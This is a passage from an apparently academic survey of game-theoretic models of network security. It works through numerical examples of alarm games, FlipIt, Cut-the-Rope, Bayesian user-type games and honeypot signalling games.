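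This result needs strong independence assumptions. What happens on a machine, and the alarms it produces, may depend only on that machine's condition and on the actions the players take there. The payoffs may still depend on other machines in the same service, which Hammar and Stadler handle by adjusting each machine's payoffs. But compromising one machine can't make another easier to break into, so the method excludes the effect that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to capture. It suits services that are well isolated from each other, but it leaves out the main difficulty of modelling an intruder who moves from machine to machine with stolen passwords.

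*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) keeps the connections but restricts their shape. Security controls, such as firewalls and login checks, are arranged either in series, where the attacker must pass each one in turn, or in parallel, where he can choose between alternative routes. Each attempt to pass a control takes time, and the attacker gains more the sooner he reaches the target. After a failure he can try again or switch to any other control he has reached, until too many failures lock him out. The defender can slow these attempts by dividing a fixed total delay among the controls. The total is fixed because delays also hinder legitimate users.

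A state in this game lists the controls within the attacker's reach and the number of failures at each, so the number of states again explodes. Tan and colleagues proved that the attacker doesn't need the whole list. He can give each control a score that depends only on the failures there and on what lies behind it, and always try the control with the highest score. A control's score measures how good his other options would have to be for him to give up on that control.

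One example shows why treating every route as separate fails. The attacker can take a slow route that is certain to work and takes 2.5 units of time. Or he can spend 1 unit on a first control, which he always gets past, to reach 20 others. Each of those takes 0.1 units and allows one attempt with a 10% chance of success. If he counts the time for the first control again on every route behind it, the slow route looks best, with a payoff of 0.082. But he has to pass the first control only once, so the best strategy has a payoff of 0.177. A defender who planned against an attacker who double-counts the first control would put the delays in the wrong places.

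In the speed tests, a standard solver failed to finish any of the networks within 15 minutes, while the new method calculated the scores for each in under 15 seconds. Finding the defender's best division of the delay took longer, up to nearly three hours on eight processor cores for networks of 450 to 600 controls. The method does not cover every case when some steps require the attacker to pass several controls in any order. Tan and colleagues proved that finding the attacker's best strategy is NP-hard when such steps are allowed. The defender in their model acts only once, before the attack begins, and only the attacker responds to new states, so the model does not help a defender decide what to do during an intrusion.

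When both sides keep acting and the network has no structure that makes the game easier to solve, researchers approximate the solution. *CyGym* (2025) describes a simulator in which a player can act on any subset of the devices at each step. It uses a version of the double oracle method, which avoids listing all strategies. The method starts with a few strategies for each side and finds the equilibrium of that small game. It then finds each side's best response among all strategies, adds both to the game, and repeats. With exact best responses, this leads to an equilibrium of the full zero-sum game. Exact best responses are infeasible to compute here, so a learning program approximates them by trial and error in the simulator.

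In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) extended this approach to simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices. They added a program that learns which devices matter most at the moment and lets the player act only on those. The number of selected devices grows very slowly, to four in a network of 10,000. Lanier and Vorobeychik proved that if leaving out devices reduces the player's payoff by at most Δ at any one step, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. They used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the limit 100Δ. Nobody knows Δ for a real network, and the proof also ignores errors in the learned estimates.

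In Lanier and Vorobeychik's experiments, the new method produced the highest average payoff per device at every network size. At 10,000 devices, it averaged 0.010, compared with 0.006 for the method it extends. This is weak evidence of a better defence because they define the game as zero-sum, so the attacker's and defender's payoffs should average zero, yet they report an average of about 0.1 for 1,000 devices. A more useful test would measure how much either side could still gain by changing its strategy, since that gain is zero at an equilibrium.

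## When the defender cannot see the attacker

In the stochastic games above, both players see the current state before they act. This assumption suits a defender who has already found a hacked web server and is deciding how to respond. But a defender often does not know whether there is an intruder. Models of this problem range from those where the defender has a detector that sometimes errs to those where the defender sees nothing.

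### Detectors that make mistakes

*A game theoretic analysis of intrusion detection in access control systems* (Alpcan and Başar, 2004) presents an early intrusion-detection game that includes sensors with imperfect detection. A detector can miss an attack or send an alert when there is no attack. A game represents both errors as a chance event between the players' choices. The attacker acts, the detector sends an alert with a probability that depends on the attacker's action, and the defender decides whether to raise the alarm, knowing only whether there was an alert.

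Suppose the company in the alarm game buys a detector that sends an alert in 90% of attacks and in 10% of rounds without one. In equilibrium, the company never raises the alarm without an alert and raises it after 93% of alerts. It therefore still raises the alarm in 5/6 of attacks, which keeps the attacker indifferent. After an alert, the company is indifferent if the probability of an attack is 1/5. If the attack rate is p, then 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 1/5, so p = 1/37. The company's average loss falls from 1 per round to 5/37, or about 0.14.

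| Attacks detected | False alerts in quiet rounds | Attack rate | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | No detector | 1/5 | −1 |
| 80% | 10% | 9/17 | −1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1/37 | −0.14 |
| 100% | 10% | 1/41 | −0.12 |
| 90% | 5% | 1/73 | −0.07 |

In equilibrium, a detector that catches 80% of attacks does not reduce the company's losses. If the company raised alarms only on alerts, it would miss the five-in-six rate needed to deter the attacker, who would then attack every time, and the company would lose 1.8 per round. The company must therefore also raise some alarms without an alert, and it loses as much as it would with no detector. Once a detector is good enough to deter attacks, halving its false alerts helps more than catching every remaining attack.

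*A Stochastic Game Model with Imperfect Information in Cyber Security* extends the idea to zero-sum stochastic games in which the defender's sensor misreports the state with a known probability. The equilibrium strategy for a perfect sensor is no longer in equilibrium, and the attacker can gain more if the defender follows it.

Errors also distort what the players learn about each other over time. In *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (2010), Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar studied players who don't know each other's payoffs. Each player records how often the other has used each action and responds to those frequencies, a process known as fictitious play. Suppose the attacker attacks in 20% of rounds, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but also raises false alerts in 10% of rounds without one. The detector then reports attacks in 26% of rounds. A defender who knows the error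 rates can subtract 0.1 from 0.26 and divide by 0.8 to recover the true rate of 0.2. When both sides can make such corrections, the game settles at the equilibrium it would have without errors.

A company that treats the reported 26% as the true attack rate raises the alarm every time, so the attacker attacks less often. The game settles at a reported rate of 1/5 and a true rate of 1/8. Here the mistake helps the company, because overcounting attacks makes it quicker to raise the alarm. A detector that missed attacks but never sent false alerts would have the opposite effect.

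The correction works only for long-run frequencies, so it can't tell the defender whether today's alert is real. It also requires good estimates of the error rates, and a company can't easily count the attacks it has missed. The proof by Nguyen and his co-authors that play converges covers only games with two actions on each side.

They also considered players who sometimes carry out the wrong action, for example because a command gets lost. A player who knows how often this happens can compensate in advance. If one alarm command in ten fails, the company can order alarms 93% of the time to achieve an alarm rate of 5/6. But if one in five fails, even ordering an alarm every time produces a rate of only 80%, so the company cannot fully compensate.

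### FlipIt: fighting over a resource in the dark

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, removed the detector altogether. Three of the four worked for RSA, a security company that had itself suffered a stealthy break-in. Their game has one resource, which could be a password, a server or an entire network. Each player has a button and a light. Pressing the button costs a fixed amount and gives that player control, and the light flashes if the other player was in control before. Neither can see the other's button, so a player has to pay for a move to find out who was in control.

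Either side can move at any time, and the game goes on forever. On a server, the defender's move might be to reinstall the software, and the attacker's might be to break in again. A player's payoff is the share of time they are in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time. If time is measured in weeks, a move with a cost of 1 cancels out the value of one week of control.

The simplest strategy is to move periodically, with a fixed interval between moves and a random starting time. (Without the random start, the opponent could predict every move.) Let r₀ and r₁ be the defender's and attacker's moves per week, and k₀ and k₁ the costs of their moves. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, an attack falls between two of the defender's moves with probability r₁/r₀. It comes at a random point in the interval, so the attacker then holds the server for half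 the interval on average. His share of the time is r₁/(2r₀), and the payoffs are:

- Defender: 1 − r₁/(2r₀) − k₀r₀
- Attacker: r₁/(2r₀) − k₁r₁

If the attacker moves more often, the same formulas apply with the roles reversed.

Suppose a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 2. The attacker's payoff is then r₁ × (1/(2r₀) − 2). The bracket is zero when the defender's rate, r₀, is 1/4. If the defender moves more often, each attack costs more than it gains, so the attacker should quit. If the defender moves less often, the attacker would speed up and overtake the defender, which can't be an equilibrium when the attacker's moves are more expensive. The defender therefore has to move at a rate of exactly 1/4.

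The attacker's rate r₁ must, in turn, make r₀ = 1/4 the defender's best choice. If the defender moves slightly faster, the attacker's share falls at a rate of r₁/(2r₀²) and the defender's costs rise at a rate of k₀. These rates are equal when r₁ = 2k₀r₀² = 1/8.

The defender reinstalls the server every four weeks. The attacker breaks in every eight weeks and controls the server a quarter of the time. The defender's payoff is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, and the attacker's is 1/4 − 2/8 = 0.

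In general, if the defender's moves cost less than the attacker's, the equilibrium rates are r₀ = 1/(2k₁) and r₁ = k₀/(2k₁²), and the payoffs are 1 − k₀/k₁ and 0. The side whose moves cost more always gets 0, and both sides get 0 if the costs are equal. As in the alarm game, the defender's rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs. If reinstalling cost 0.5 instead of 1, the defender would still do it every four weeks, but attacks would come half as often and the defender's payoff would rise to 0.75.

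### Driving the attacker out

The defender can do better by committing to a rate slightly above 1/4. An attacker who knows this rate quits, so the defender always keeps the server and pays slightly more than 1/4 per week for moves, for a payoff of almost 0.75. With equal costs, commitment raises the defender's payoff from 0 to almost 0.5. Van Dijk and colleagues show that deterrence is the defender's best plan as long as an attacker's move costs at least 54% of a defender's move. Below that, the defender does better to move rarely and let the attacker control the server most of the time.

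The credibility problem from the alarm game returns, because once the attacker has gone, every reinstallation is wasted. But the defender risks very little by trying a rate of 0.26. The defender's payoff is 0.74 if the attacker quits. If the attacker doesn't notice and keeps attacking every eight weeks, the payoff is 0.4996, almost the same as in equilibrium.

### Regular or random moves?

Players can also draw each interval between moves independently at random. Van Dijk and colleagues call this a renewal strategy. They proved that, at a given average rate, periodic moves always do better than random intervals if the opponent uses a periodic or renewal strategy and learns nothing about individual moves.

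The player who moved last is in control, so each player wants their last move to be as recent as possible. If the defender moves exactly every four weeks, their last move was two weeks ago on average. If the intervals are random but still average four weeks, the last move tends to be further back, because a given moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. With exponentially distributed intervals, which make a move equally likely at every moment, the last move was four weeks ago on average. Switching from periodic to exponential moves would reduce the defender's share of control from 75% to 57% against an attacker who breaks in every eight weeks.

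The result reverses if the attacker learns the time of the defender's last move whenever he moves. He can then work out a periodic schedule and break in immediately after each reinstallation, so the defender pays for every move but controls the server for almost no time. Each attack now gains the attacker a whole interval instead of half of one, so a periodic defender has to move more than once every two weeks, instead of once every four, to deter him. The defender's payoff from deterrence drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

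If the intervals between the defender's moves are exponentially distributed, the attacker's information is useless, because knowing when the last move happened doesn't help him predict the next one. His best response is to attack periodically or quit. The defender still has to move once every two weeks on average to make him quit, again for a payoff of 0.5, but loses much less by moving too rarely. At 0.4 moves per week, the defender gets about 0.28 with exponential intervals and −0.4 with periodic ones.

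van Dijk and colleagues did better in simulations with a combination, waiting for a fixed time after each move and then for a random one. When an attacker's move cost twice as much as a defender's, this raised the defender's payoff from 0.5 to 0.72. With costs of 5 and 10, the best schedule they found had a fixed wait of 12 time units and a random wait averaging about 6. The fixed wait avoids moves in quick succession, which gain little, and the random wait keeps the attacker from timing his moves precisely. Whether some other renewal strategy would do better still is an open question. *QFlip* (2019) instead looks at the problem from the side of the player with last-move information, and uses reinforcement learning to choose when to move.

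### Versions of FlipIt

FlipIt treats everything the defender owns as one resource. *FlipThem* (2014) extends the game to several resources. In its AND model, the attacker needs to control all of them, while in its OR model one is enough. If he controls each of two servers a quarter of the time, independently, he controls both 1/16 of the time and at least one 7/16 of the time. The same reinstallation schedule may therefore be adequate for one system and poor for another.

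*A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games* (2019) uses a version of the game played on a network, where the attacker must start from a publicly accessible machine. In each round, both players choose a machine to take over, and in the variant the paper tests, neither player ever learns whether a move worked.

Other versions change what the players see, what control is worth, or who plays. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), the attacker is hidden but can see everything the defender does. *Flip the Cloud* (2015) connects FlipIt to a second game in which whoever controls a cloud service sends commands to a robot, which must decide whether to trust them. The value of control depends on how much the robot trusts the cloud. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds an insider to the periodic game.

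van Dijk and colleagues suggest giving each side a cheap move and a thorough one. An attacker could use a published software flaw or one that nobody else knows about, and a defender could patch the server or reinstall it. Patching would not remove an attacker who had used the unknown flaw. This would be a useful change, because in the basic game every move succeeds.

### Looking for an attacker on the move

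In FlipIt, the defender doesn't know whether there is an attacker in the system. In Cut-the-Rope, the defender assumes there is one and has to decide where to look for him. The game is played on an attack graph. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which uses the game to guide language-model agents, describes it as follows.

The attacker starts at an unknown point θ and follows a path π towards a target. Between inspections, he advances a random number of steps, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The chance of n steps is f(n) = λⁿe^(−λ)/n!. Since his path has an end, the model rescales these chances to add up to 1 over the points on the path:

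P(c | π, θ) = f(steps from θ to c) / Σ f(steps from θ to x), where the sum runs over all points x on the path.

The defender inspects point c with probability σ(c), and can inspect any permitted point except the target. The chance of catching the attacker is Σ σ(c) P(c | π, θ), summed over the points the defender can inspect. The defender chooses σ to minimise the attacker's highest chance of escape over all paths and starting points:

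min over σ, max over π and θ, of 1 − Σ σ(c) P(c | π, θ).

Suppose an attacker can get from a web server to a database through either a mail server or a workstation, and advances two steps on average between inspections. If he starts at the web server and goes through the mail server, then at the next inspection he is at the web server with probability 0.2, the mail server with probability 0.4 and the database with probability 0.4. If he starts at the mail server, he is still there with probability 1/3. The defender's best strategy is to inspect the mail server and the workstation half the time each, which catches him with probability at least 1/6. The probability is lowest when he starts at one of these two machines, because he is then only one step from the database.

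If both routes passed through a single gateway just before the database, the defender could inspect that gateway every time and catch the attacker with probability at least 6/19, nearly twice the 1/6 guaranteed in the original network. More frequent inspections also help. In the original network, if the attacker advances only one step on average between inspections, the guaranteed chance of catching him rises to 2/9, and the defender should sometimes inspect the web server too.

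Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the defender as minimising the attacker's chance of success, but their formula measures the attacker's chance of escaping an inspection. In the example, if he starts at the web server and the defender inspects only that machine, he escapes with probability 0.8 but has reached the database with probability only 0.4. The formula also treats each inspection separately. A defender who has just found the mail server clean should think it more likely that the attacker is somewhere else, but the model does not include this update.

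### Acting on incomplete evidence

A partially observed stochastic game uses such evidence. It has the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of an ordinary stochastic game, plus a set of possible observations for each player, such as an alert or no alert. The defender observes o with probability O(o | s′) when the new state is s′. The defender does not see the state, so it has to choose actions based on all past observations and actions.

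The defender can summarise this history in a belief, which gives a probability b(s) for each state s. After taking action d and observing o, the defender updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) is proportional to O(o | s′) Σ b(s) σ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, d), summed over all states s and attacker actions a.

The term σ(a | s) is the probability that the attacker chooses action a in state s. To interpret an alert, the defender therefore needs to know the attacker's strategy, which is part of what the game is supposed to determine. Suppose a detector sends an alert in 80% of the hours when an intruder is on a server and in 10% of the other hours. An alert then raises the probability of an intruder to 47% if the defender believes intruders are there 10% of the time, and to 67% if the defender believes they are there 20% of the time.

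If the attacker can't see everything either, he has to form beliefs about the defender's beliefs, the defender has to form beliefs about those, and so on. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with time. A defender who chooses one of three actions and receives one of two observations each hour can have more than 60 million different histories after ten hours. Using beliefs instead of histories doesn't solve this, because the defender can hold infinitely many different beliefs about even a two-state network.

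Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, assumed that the attacker sees everything but the defender does not. This is cautious because a defence that wins against a fully informed attacker also wins against one who sees less. They knew of no practical tool for analysing partially observed games, so they converted theirs into a game with full observation and solved it with the tool PRISM-games. They proved that the resulting defence also works in the original game, provided that only events that the defender can observe trigger defensive actions. The proof does not cover goals with a deadline, such as keeping the attacker out for the next ten steps.

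Another option is to approximate a solution. Hammar (2022) models intrusion prevention with a defender who has only partial observations, and looks for strategies by having simulated players learn against each other. The method also uses optimal stopping, the theory of when to take an action such as cutting off access. Deciding only when to act leaves far fewer strategies to search than choosing freely among actions at every step.

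### How blind are real players?

FlipIt avoids these difficulties by giving the players almost no information. Collins and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for both sides. Attackers usually know which machines they control, and defenders get noisy evidence from logs and intrusion detection systems. Van Dijk and colleagues accept part of this objection. In their password example, an attacker can check whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, while a defender who resets it doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it.

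The attacker's extra knowledge makes FlipIt's basic result too optimistic for the defender. An attacker whose software reports back from the server every minute learns almost immediately, and with little effort, when he has lost control, so he can break in again after every reinstallation. In the earlier example, each break-in costs him 2, so he profits if the intervals between reinstallations average more than two weeks, however random they are. The table shows what it takes to make different attackers quit when a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 2.

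| What the attacker learns | Defender's schedule | Moves per week to deter him | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender's average rate | Periodic | Just over 0.25 | Almost 0.75 |
| The time of the last move, when he moves himself | Periodic | Just over 0.5 | Almost 0.5 |
| The time of the last move, when he moves himself | Exponential | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The time of the last move, when he moves himself | Fixed wait, then random | About 0.28 | 0.72 |
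| Any loss of control, immediately | Periodic | Just over 0.5 | Almost 0.5 |

The combined schedule of fixed and random waits would fail against the attacker who notices a loss of control immediately. He would take the server back each time, and the defender would pay 0.28 per week for almost no control.

The defender's alerts have the opposite effect. Suppose a detector notices half of all break-ins immediately, and the defender then reinstalls the server at once. The average attack then gains the attacker half as much, so an attacker who knows only the average rate of reinstallation quits if the defender also reinstalls without an alert slightly more than once every eight weeks. The defender's payoff rises from almost 0.75 to almost 0.875. Each false alert causes an unnecessary reinstallation, so the detector is worth having if it produces fewer than one false alert every eight weeks.

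If the defender has this detector and the attacker notices any loss of control, the defender again has to move slightly more than once every four weeks, and its payoff is almost 0.75 before counting false alerts. The two corrections cancel out here only because the detector catches exactly half the break-ins. A defender with a worse detector would have to move more often than in the basic game.

FlipIt measures success by time in control, a limitation that more information would not remove. Van Dijk and colleagues intend the game for attackers who want lasting control, not for those with a single mission. A thief who needs ten minutes to copy a customer database does as well by controlling the system a quarter of the time as by controlling it all the time.

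## What each side knows about the other

The players in FlipIt can't see each other's moves, but each knows what a move costs the other. Most security games likewise assume complete information and full rationality. A real company rarely knows this much about an intruder, and often doesn't know whether a particular user is one.

### When there may be no attacker

Suppose the company in the alarm game deals with one user at a time. With probability m, the user is an attacker, who can attack or wait. Otherwise, the user is a customer, who never attacks. As before, an alarm costs the company 1 and an attack without an alarm costs it 5.

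This is a Bayesian game. It has players, actions and payoffs like any other game, but each player also has a type, which covers private characteristics such as aims or skill. Players know their own type but only the probabilities of the other player's types. A strategy gives an action, or a mixture of actions, for every type. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type's strategy is a best response. If the defender has only one type, the defender's strategy d has to maximise

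Σ P(θ) U(d, a(θ), θ), summed over all attacker types θ.

Here P(θ) is the probability of type θ and a(θ) is that type's strategy, which must in turn be a best response to d. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this approach in the 1960s. It adds an imaginary participant called "Nature", who draws the type at random before play begins. *Modelling and Analysis of Network Security* (Zhang, Jiang and Wu, 2015) explains that this turns the defender's ignorance about a user into a risk with definite probabilities.

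In the example, raising the alarm gives the company −1. Not raising it gives −5mp, where p is the probability that an attacker attacks. The equilibrium depends on m:

- If m is below 1/5, an alarm costs more than it saves even if every attacker attacks. The company never raises the alarm, every attacker attacks, and the company loses 5m per round on average.
- If m is above 1/5, the company raises the alarm with probability 5/6, an attacker attacks with probability 1/(5m), and the company loses 1 per round.

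If half the users are attackers, for example, each attacker attacks with probability 2/5, so attacks occur in 1/5 of rounds, the same as when an attacker was always present.

When m is below 1/5, the company makes the same decisions it would make under the fixed-risk method. That method normally fails because attackers respond to the company's decisions. Here they already attack at every opportunity, so they cannot exploit the missing alarms by attacking more.

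The threshold is the cost of an alarm divided by the cost of a breach. Collins and colleagues point out that nothing in the real world particularly justifies this table's ratio of 1/5. A wrong estimate of m also increases the company's losses. If the company believes m is 0.1 when it is really 0.4, it never raises the alarm and loses 2 per round instead of 1. The opposite mistake is less harmful, with a loss of at most 0.92 instead of 0.5.

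Liu, Comaniciu and Man (2006), in *A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks*, studied a similar problem in networks where devices connect directly to each other. Running an IDS uses a device's limited energy, so monitoring a harmless neighbour is a loss, like a false alarm. By the logic of the alarm game, a device should save its energy while it assigns a very low probability to its neighbour being malicious. Liu et al. analysed a static game and a dynamic one in which the defender keeps updating this probability, and considered the dynamic version more realistic.

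### Updating beliefs about a user

Suppose the company deals with the same user over many rounds and finds out after each round whether the user attacked. A single attack proves that the user is an attacker. After a quiet round, Bayes' rule lowers the probability from m to

m′ = m(1 − p)/(1 − mp).

If the company starts at m = 1/2 and both sides play the equilibrium of each round separately, the probability falls to 0.375 after one quiet round, 0.22 after two and 0.02 after three. It is then below 1/5, so the company stops raising alarms.

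But an attacker who foresees this will wait three rounds without losing anything, then gain 5 from an attack that is certain to succeed. He averages 0 if he plays each round separately, so playing that way is not an equilibrium of the longer game. The usual solution for such games is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response at every stage, given that player's beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. A company using this solution has to allow for attackers who behave well in order to build trust.

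The defender also has to see what the user did. Collins and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the defender can observe all of a user's actions and wants to know whether the user is malicious. It is much less reasonable for stealthy attackers, because the defender may have missed an attack in a round with no detected attack.

Types can also distinguish kinds of attacker. In *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), the defender must decide whether an intruder is a strategic spy or a naive spammer. In equilibrium, the defender picks a threshold at random from a continuous range that always includes high values. If the threshold were fixed, a spy would know exactly how far he could go without being identified.

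### A honeypot game

Defenders can also hide their own characteristics. In a signalling game, one player has a private type and sends a message, which may be misleading. The other player sees the message, updates their beliefs and acts. *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* uses such a game to model a defender who can disguise a honeypot as a normal machine or a normal machine as a honeypot. Honeypots are a limited resource, as *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* emphasises, so the defender must decide how many to use and how to present them.

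*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves a signaling game in which the message is how busy a machine looks. The defender can choose the number of honeypots and how busy each one looks, but can't change how busy the real machines look, because that depends on the work they do.

Suppose a company has 20 real machines, ten that look busy and ten that look quiet. The attacker knows these proportions and the number of honeypots, but not which machines are honeypots. The table gives invented payoffs for an attack on each kind of machine. An attack on a honeypot benefits the company because it reveals the attacker's methods without doing damage.

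| Machine | Company's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Real, busy | −6 | 5 |
| Real, quiet | −3 | 2 |
| Honeypot, busy | 9 | −10 |
| Honeypot, quiet | 3 | −4 |

Each honeypot costs the company 1 to run, and making it look busy costs another 1.5.

With five busy honeypots, the attacker is indifferent to attacking busy machines, because his possible losses (5 × 10) equal his possible gains (10 × 5). The same is true of quiet machines with five quiet honeypots, since 5 × 4 equals 10 × 2. The equilibrium therefore changes at five and at ten honeypots. In the table, M is the total number of honeypots, and the numbers of busy and quiet honeypots are averages.

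| Honeypots | How they look | Attacks on busy machines | Attacks on quiet machines | Company's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | All busy | Always | Always | 6.5M − 90 |
| 5 to 10 | 5 busy, the rest quiet | Half the time | Always | 2M − 60 |
| More than 10 | 5 busy, the rest quiet | One time in six | Never | −M − 10 |

With fewer than five honeypots, every machine is worth attacking. Between five and ten, the attacker has to attack busy machines half the time to keep the company willing to use both kinds of honeypot. At that rate, a busy honeypot earns 4.5 from attacks minus 1.5 for the extra cost of looking busy. That leaves 3 before its running cost, the same as a quiet honeypot that is always attacked. With more than ten, quiet machines are no longer worth attacking, and attacking busy machines one time in six is just enough to cover the extra cost of looking busy.

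The company does best with 11 honeypots, which reduce its loss from 90 to 21. A twelfth would only add to the cost. The company could reduce its loss further, to about 18.5, by committing to keep slightly more than five honeypots busy. The attacker would then leave all the machines alone, and the company would lose only the cost of the honeypots.

The result depends on the attacker being unable to recognise a honeypot. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) notes that attackers have tools to detect the virtual machines that often host honeypots. With 11 honeypots, about six look quiet, and the company needs at least five of them to go undetected. If a tool recognised more than one in six of these and never mistook a real machine for a honeypot, the attacker could profitably attack all the other quiet machines.

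Pawlick and colleagues added a detector to a general signalling game. They found that detectors with a high detection rate encourage more honest signals than detectors with a low false-alarm rate. In some of their numerical examples, a more accurate detector also helped the deceiver, so better detection tools for attackers may not always make honeypots less useful.

### Prediction and advice

Zhu and Rass present an equilibrium in network security as both a guide to action and a prediction of the outcome. Collins and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, object that advice requires far more knowledge than prediction. Their argument has four steps:

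1. Players can reach a predicted equilibrium by trial and error, knowing only their own payoffs.
2. Security researchers use the equilibrium as advice, which the defender has to calculate.
3. Calculating most kinds of equilibrium requires knowing the whole game, including the attacker's actions and payoffs.
4. Real defenders don't know the whole game.

It follows that defenders usually cannot calculate the strategy that researchers advise them to use.

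The first step holds only for some games, because in others simple learning rules can cycle without reaching equilibrium. This makes equilibrium less reliable as a prediction but no easier to use as advice. The second step leaves out advice that needs no exact equilibrium, such as Bier's point that a defender with a small budget may do best to leave some targets undefended.

The third step has exceptions. Calculating the alarm rate of 5/6 requires knowing only the attacker's payoffs, but the company knows least about these. The zero-sum guarantee is a more useful exception because it requires knowing only upper limits on the defender's own losses.

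The fourth step is convincing for payoffs but less so for actions. Collins and colleagues accept that a defender can use a commercial scanner to list the options of an attacker who is limited to published software flaws. They argue that this is impossible with a well-resourced, stealthy attacker, because a defender who can't see what the attacker does can hardly know everything the attacker is able to do. This argument is weaker for routine attacks, so a company that mainly faces those has more reason to trust a calculated equilibrium.

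### Sets of possible games

Collins and colleagues propose that models include several possible games instead of one. A collection of action sets {A₁, A₂, …} replaces the attacker's single action set, and a collection {U₁, U₂, …} replaces the single set of payoff functions. For example, A₁ might contain only attacks on published flaws, while A₂ also includes an attack on a flaw only the attacker knows about. The defender knows the collections but has to learn from experience which game is real. Collins and colleagues suggest the same treatment for an unknown number of attackers.

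Bayesian games already do some of this, but Collins and colleagues find the usual types too crude. Many models describe an attacker by a unitless "strength" score or allow only two payoff functions. Collins and colleagues would prefer types based on something measurable, such as which of a system's vulnerabilities the attacker can exploit. But a system with 20 vulnerabilities would then have about a million attacker types, so a modeller would still have to simplify.

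If the defender can assign a probability to each possible game, the result is a Bayesian game with more types. The proposal therefore adds most when the defender has no good probabilities and has to learn. It doesn't help with an attack that nobody has thought of, because none of the sets would contain it.

### Planning for an unknown attacker

In a zero-sum game, the defender can use the minimax strategy, which limits the expected loss whatever the attacker wants. The defender still needs a complete list of possible attacks. Robust optimisation handles uncertain numbers in a similar way, by choosing the plan with the best worst-case result.

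Suppose the attacker in the alarm game can see the alarm rate, but the company doesn't know whether a breach would gain him 5 or 10. A rate just above 5/6 deters him only if he would gain 5, while a rate just above 10/11 deters him in both cases. A cautious company chooses the higher rate and loses about 0.08 more per round than it would if the lower rate deterred him. If it chose the lower rate and he would gain 10, it would lose 5/3 per round instead of 10/11.

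The same method works for uncertain detection rates. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) describes earlier work that used it in a stochastic game about wireless sensor networks. Consider a detector that catches between 80% and 90% of attacks and sends false alerts in 10% of quiet rounds. The company can raise the alarm after every alert and in slightly more than 1/6 of the other rounds. This stops more than 5/6 of attacks at any detection rate in the range, so an attacker who knows the policy stays away. The company pays about 0.25 per round for false alarms. If it knew the rate was 90%, it would pay only about 0.09.

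Adversarial risk analysis uses probabilities where robust optimisation uses worst cases. The defender estimates how likely each possible attacker is, predicts how each would respond to each defence, and chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss. In the example with unknown gains, the higher alarm rate is better only if the probability that the attacker would gain 10 is above 1/11. The defender doesn't have to assume that the attacker plays an equilibrium strategy, but needs credible probabilities. If the attacker also tries to predict the defender's analysis, the defender must also estimate how far the attacker takes this reasoning.

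The defender can also learn during play. Xu and colleagues proved that fictitious play, in which each side responds to the other's past behaviour, leads to the defender's best equilibrium in their honeypot game. The proof requires the defender to keep varying the share of honeypots slightly around its best value. An attacker who sees 15 busy machines and knows that ten are real can work out that five are honeypots. The method still assumes that both sides know the share of honeypots and how often real machines look busy, so it replaces only part of the knowledge that an equilibrium calculation requires.

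Other learning rules require the defender to observe only its own losses. Over a long enough time, they do almost as well on average as the best single action. This answers the objection of Collins and colleagues most directly, but the defender has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, and in network security trying one can lead to a breach. Learning is more practical for frequent, minor attacks than for a rare theft of an entire database.

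### Players who make mistakes

Even a company that knew the attacker's payoffs could not be sure he would choose his best action. Collins and colleagues note that people struggle to work out their own payoffs, and recommend that modelers state what kind of rationality they assume the players have.

A quantal response model assumes that players make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If V(a) is the attacker's expected payoff from action a, he chooses it with probability

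P(a) = e^(λV(a)) / Σ e^(λV(b)), summed over all his actions b.

The parameter λ measures how carefully a player chooses. At λ = 0, the player picks at random, and as λ increases, the player gets closer to always choosing the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose this way, and each responds to the other's actual probabilities of choosing each action.

If the company commits to an alarm rate of 0.9, the attacker gets −0.4 on average from attacking and 0 from waiting. A fully rational attacker would wait, but with λ = 1 he attacks 40% of the time, since e^(−0.4)/(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.40. The company's loss rises from 0.9 to 1.10 per round, so it would do better to raise the alarm every time and lose 1. Against a more careful attacker with λ = 5, the best alarm rate is about 0.92, which gives a loss of 0.95.

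The company needs data to choose λ, and a value from one study may not suit another game. If a modeller multiplied all the payoffs by ten, λ would have to be a tenth as large to describe the same behaviour. Experiments with people can provide estimates, but the subjects may not behave like real attackers.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes systematic biases rather than random mistakes. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses matter more to them than equal gains. They also tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

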